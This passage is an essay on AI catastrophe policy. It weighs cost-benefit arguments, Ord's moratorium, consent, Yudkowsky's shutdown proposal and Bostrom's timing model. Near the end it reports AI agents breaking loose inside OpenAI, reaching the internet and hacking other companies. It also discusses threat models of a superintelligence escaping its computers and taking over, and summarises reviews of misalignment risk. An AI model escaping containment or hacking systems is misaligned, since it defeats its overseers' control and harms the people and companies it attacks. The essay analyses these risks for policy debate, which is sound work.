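Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of future lives, because the argument from that value "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a minuscule reduction in existential risk. A government that believed this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might also build underground colonies permanently cut off from everyone else, and pay for all this by taxing consumption and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. It would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

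Their alternative uses Ord's figures and gives future generations no weight. They take his 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and add his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord thinks such a war would probably not destroy humanity's potential, but it could kill billions. The chance of avoiding all three for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people.

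A 17% risk per century, spread evenly, is about 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine, and an American's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

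They then price a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research:

| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost over the decade | under $400 billion |
| Fall in the risk of global catastrophe | at least 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | at least 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per statistical life | $1.27 trillion |
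| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans alive today | about $517 billion |

Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think the programme is more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the programme's benefits are more than twenty times its costs.

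The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. They support it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. If Ord is roughly right, that is a thirtieth of the decade's risk, which seems a modest reduction for $400 billion. If the risk of global catastrophe were instead one in 1,000 per century, there would be only 0.01 points to remove in a decade, and the programme could never pay for itself.

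Very little of the money goes to AI. Most of it goes to pandemic defences. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over ten years, whereas Jones wanted more than $310 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley's policy would also exclude some measures that someone with Ord's priorities has reason to want, such as the most cautious regulation of new technology and safety measures too expensive to justify by the lives they save in the near term. Refuges, where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and rebuild, would fail the same cost–benefit test because they save hardly anyone now alive. But Shulman and Thornley allow an exception for refuges, since cost–benefit analysis can include what citizens are willing to pay to honour their moral commitments. If Americans would each give $5 a year for the sake of the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

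Under this scheme, future people count for as much as present voters are willing to pay on their behalf. Ord wants them to have some standing of their own. He suggested to Fitch that ombudspersons for future generations might hold seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords.

Shulman and Thornley reply that leaving out measures that fail the ordinary cost–benefit test reduces safety only slightly, because the best measures pass and later ones add less. Suppose a pandemic catastrophe requires both an outbreak and a failure to contain it, each with a 10% chance, so the risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point. This argument is persuasive for laboratories and monitoring stations but less so for AI, where the danger comes from building a particular kind of system. Declining to build that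 system could remove most of the risk at once, however much the government has already spent on research.

### A moratorium rather than a pause

By 2026 Ord was asking for much more than extra spending on existential risk. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he told 80,000 Hours that he now prefers the word "moratorium", because a "pause" suggests that we still want to reach superintelligence, only slightly later. Work resumes by default when a pause ends, whereas a moratorium stays in force until people decide to lift it. He compares it to deciding not to go skydiving. You set no date for taking it up, but you could change your mind if your child later showed you good evidence that it is safe.

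He leaves open where to draw the line. It could be a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how much they can rise each year, or a cap on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised several ways this could backfire, and Ord accepted that they were possible. A moratorium that came too early might look like a false alarm and provoke a backlash, making it harder to impose another when the danger was real. As Ord restated the worry, a moratorium may become harder to maintain the longer it lasts, and the built-up pressure may be released when it ends. Chip factories would also keep producing, so lifting the ban could bring a sudden jump. Slower companies would catch up with the leaders at the permitted limit, and the larger group of evenly matched rivals might race harder afterwards.

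Ord thinks a moratorium would be more likely to get easier to keep than harder, though he doesn't claim to know. People would come to see it as normal, and investors who had bet on unlimited progress would write off their losses and move on. If chips were the problem, governments might only need to stop one company, ASML, from making the machines that produce the most advanced ones.

The ASML proposal might well work, but it turns a ban on one kind of AI into control over the supply of chips for everything else, and its drawbacks grow accordingly. The other worries bear directly on option value, because waiting is worth something only if the choice is still there afterwards and is no worse than before. A moratorium that ended with more chips, more competitors and less public trust would keep humanity's options open but make some of them more dangerous.

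### Asking the other passengers

Ord's case for a moratorium rests partly on expected deaths. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million, more than died in the Second World War, without counting anyone unborn. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is putting far less effort into avoiding this than it put into that war. An opponent can reply that if superintelligence would prevent more than 80 million deaths by curing diseases, the same calculation favours building it, as it does in Jones's more optimistic cases.

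The rest of Ord's case is about permission. He thinks companies should meet the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers. He also thinks it would be illegitimate to create superintelligence unless at least half the people on Earth thought it a good idea, and most people have not yet considered the question.

The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the lack of consent in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). A taxi driver reaches a bridge that has started to lift and asks whether you and your family would like him to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would of course say no. But the driver did ask, whereas the leading AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

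The driver ought to ask you even if the jump has a favourable expected value. If you were on the way to hospital, and jumping the bridge would improve your chances of living through the night, he would have a good reason to offer the jump and you would have a good reason to accept, but he still wouldn't be entitled to decide for you.

The same goes for what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction he would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. That may well be reasonable for him to accept for himself, but other people have their own limits. Häggström adds that if companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases.

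It is harder to see how eight billion people could consent. In medicine each patient can refuse, but no large engineering project would go ahead if every person on Earth could veto it. Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense is unworkable here. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw nothing like this happening. He thinks companies would need this consent even if there were no risk of catastrophe, because success would transform work and the rest of society.

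Patients waiting for a cure haven't agreed to a moratorium either. To give their complaint less weight, a defender of the consent argument has to hold that exposing people to a new danger requires their permission and that withholding a new benefit does not. This is close to the distinction between causing and allowing harm, which Pummer used against Ord in the asteroid case. Many people accept that distinction, but it is a substantial moral premise. Ord's threshold is also lenient. A gamble with a 10% risk of extinction would meet it if just over half of humanity voted in favor, even though the generations who would never exist if the gamble failed would have had no vote.

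## Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an article in TIME on 29 March 2023 calling for AI development to be shut down. He wrote that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. This argument does not depend on a vast future or on anyone's consent. The open letter that Ord signed, published the same day, called for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky respected its signatories but refused to join them because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

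### Why six months would not help

Yudkowsky thinks that people could in principle build an AI that cares about them, but that nobody yet knows how. Modern systems are enormous arrays of numbers that their makers can't interpret. An AI that didn't care about us would have no reason to spare us, and it could use the atoms in our bodies for something else. He compares our chances against it to those of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also says that a laboratory might cross the critical threshold without noticing.

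Like Ord in *The Precipice*, Yudkowsky thinks people can't rely on trial and error. If the first AI able to kill everyone has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to try again. Its makers therefore have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, and scientists and engineers rarely get anything right the first time.

More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky guesses that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could take at least half as long. A six-month pause would cover about a sixtieth of those 30 years. He offers little support for the estimate beyond this rough analogy, but his case against a short pause would hold even if the work took only five years.

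### What he asks for

Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no end date (like the moratorium Ord came to favour) and no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of graphics processors, or GPUs, on which companies train their most powerful models, and would track every GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the limit as better algorithms let developers build powerful systems with less of it.

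He might allow one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but he would drop it immediately if it complicated the agreement. This is the closest he comes in the article to considering the medical benefits that would be lost in a halt.

Yudkowsky thinks the agreement's members should be willing to destroy a GPU cluster by airstrike if a country outside the agreement is building one. He also wants them to say openly that they consider preventing extinction by AI more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Some readers took this as a proposal to launch nuclear weapons at countries that refused to sign. In an addendum two days later, he explained that he meant a conventional strike, which the members should carry out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons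 first. He wants countries to announce in advance what they would attack, because a government that wrongly expects them to back down might stumble into war. He concedes that most treaties bind only their signatories and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary, but he cites Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

In another addendum, Yudkowsky defends mentioning force. He thinks anyone who proposes a treaty should say that making it effective may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He wrote that he was frank about these harms partly to help people who wanted to argue honestly that the harms were too great.

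Yudkowsky asks countries to run only "some risk" of a nuclear exchange to prevent AI extinction. Whether they should depends on the size of each risk, so his position invites a comparison of costs and benefits, even though putting AI extinction above nuclear war sounds like lexical priority.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a nuclear war would kill 60% of people, that a strike on a datacentre has a 10% chance of starting one, and that the strike would remove all danger from AI. The strike would then kill 6% of people in expectation. If AI would otherwise have a 95% chance of killing everyone, the strike is clearly worth it. If that chance were 1%, the strike would kill six times as many people as it saved. The break-even point is 6%, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of war were 30% and the strike removed only half the danger, because the country could rebuild underground,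 the break-even point would rise to roughly 36%.

This calculation leaves out people not yet born. Including them would make the strike easier to justify at low probabilities of extinction, because the survivors of a nuclear war could probably rebuild. But Yudkowsky doesn't use that argument. He writes about his fear that Nina, his partner's daughter, who has just lost a tooth, won't live to grow up. His conclusion depends far more on the probability of extinction than on how many people might live in the future, so people who care only about those alive today could accept it. However, they would also have to consider how superintelligence might benefit people alive today.

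### Surgery or Russian roulette

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes up that question from the person-affecting view, which he had discussed only briefly in 2003. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had called for a global ban the year before in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within a few decades.

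Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient's risk of dying each day without the operation is small but adds up. The patient may die during the operation but could also gain many healthy years from it.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if

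(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

Here the only alternative to launching now is never launching. People could also wait while researchers made the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer make up for that year's deaths. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to

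(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This gives the following waits in years, for three levels of initial risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0 | 0 | never launch |
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 35.5 |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 8.8 | 22.1 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The wait is short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished. Very slow progress can also favour launching early, because waiting achieves little. But if the risk is extreme and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the model itself is never to launch.

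A reader as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can therefore use Bostrom's model to justify a long halt. Starting from a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, she would wait 35 years, slightly longer than the minimum Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. But she would then launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, a risk he would never accept.

The model also overstates the harm of waiting. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. At the actual rate, with safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, the best choice under the formula would be to wait until the risk was about 6% instead of 19%. The threshold would rise as today's population aged, but the best delay would still be longer than the table shows.

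In Bostrom's analysis, the optimal wait is longer if people value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, and shorter if the old, the sick and the poor are given more weight. In another version, safety research speeds up once a complete system exists, because researchers can test it. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky would regard this as the most dangerous point at which to pause, since he expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to escape from the computers that hold it.

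Bostrom also lists ways a halt could go wrong. One that exempted national security could push AI work into the military. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by allowing no exceptions, but a strict worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere else. The body that enforced the ban might also become oppressive. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, rather than banning it permanently.

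### What the surgery analogy leaves out

The most obvious objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations, which were the whole basis of his argument in 2003. He acknowledges this, and has since explained that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the complete truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He also argues that governments behave more like servants of their existing citizens than like impartial guardians of everyone who might ever live. That is fair, but a government can give future people little weight and still care whether there are any.

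Critics also point out that the model assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to a certainty that 97% of people die. Suppose someone offered to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40, so accepting the offer is the better choice under the simple model. Almost everyone would find the offer monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants.

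Bostrom replies that the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. His later models include some of what the simple one ignores. He also suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, in effect distinguishing causing harm from allowing it. This is a weak defence of launching a superintelligence, because whoever launches it does more than allow something to happen.

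In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which he makes the bold claim that we should hurry but retreats, when challenged, to the modest claim that he has only calculated what a particular moral view implies. Bostrom states that his analysis supports no particular policy, but he opens his abstract by saying flatly that developing superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, and many readers will remember that sentence better than the qualifications.

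Häggström also objects that the models count people's wellbeing but mostly ignore their other preferences. He expects that ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the young also want their grandparents to live. Häggström is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, because a heart patient decides for himself, and his family doesn't die with him if the operation fails.

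Bostrom's results also depend on AI greatly extending life. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) measure the benefit in consumption instead. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover to growth of 5–40% under an AI that takes control and serves people well. They then calculate what risk of immediate extinction would be worth accepting for the faster growth. If wellbeing rises with consumption without limit (they use a logarithmic function), the acceptable risk ranges from about 6% to 91%, depending on the growth rate and how much people discount the future. If people are more averse to risk, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, the acceptable risk is at most about 13 in a million.

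Growiec and Prettner consider the more cautious assumption realistic, and conclude that if society can't eliminate the risk, it would often do better not to build the technology. Their calculation doesn't include longer lifespans, the benefit that made people in Jones's model willing to accept such large risks. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth therefore has much less reason to hurry than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

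### How likely is extinction?

Yudkowsky remains pessimistic. Rob Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in *The Problem* (2025) that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Growiec and Prettner report expert estimates of the risk ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky).

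Lawfare's reviewer thought the 2025 book left three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that a probability above 98% is not justified. That figure is demanding because, if extinction requires three things to go wrong, each must be about 99.3% likely, given the ones before it.

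But a risk well below 98% could justify a halt. In the airstrike illustration, 50% would be enough even on the less favourable assumptions. It is therefore much easier to show that Yudkowsky is overconfident than to show that his policy is wrong. A critic of the policy has to argue that the probability of catastrophe is low or that enforcement would do great harm.

One argument for a lower probability of catastrophe, which made Ord more hopeful, is that gradual progress gives people smaller failures to learn from. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill wrote that he expects roughly three to five years of progress in a single year once AI fully automates AI research. He considers that acceleration the key challenge, but it is still far from a sudden leap to godlike intelligence.

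Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the book's online material by arguing that developers have to give an AI the right goals before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that those goals must then hold up in the new conditions after it becomes that powerful. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* grants that there could be warnings, since an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try if it expected stronger AIs to come later. But an AI that could be 95% confident of success would still be in a situation no earlier system had faced.

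This seems right, but it shows only that one step will remain untested, and gradual progress could make that step small. Engineers can open a bridge of a new design without first seeing one collapse, because lessons from earlier bridges still apply. Lessons from weaker AI systems will still apply only if a system that could win a fight with humanity behaves much like one that couldn't.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts several failures that people could already learn from. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incident was much worse than the company had implied. People survived and investigated, as the gradual view predicts, but they could learn only from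 what the company disclosed. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another such warning.

Evidence about current systems is somewhat more reassuring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's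 internal report.

With access to much more internal data, METR examined a different danger, AI speeding up AI research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, their record is little evidence that stronger models will be safe, and faster research leaves less time to find out whether they are. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.
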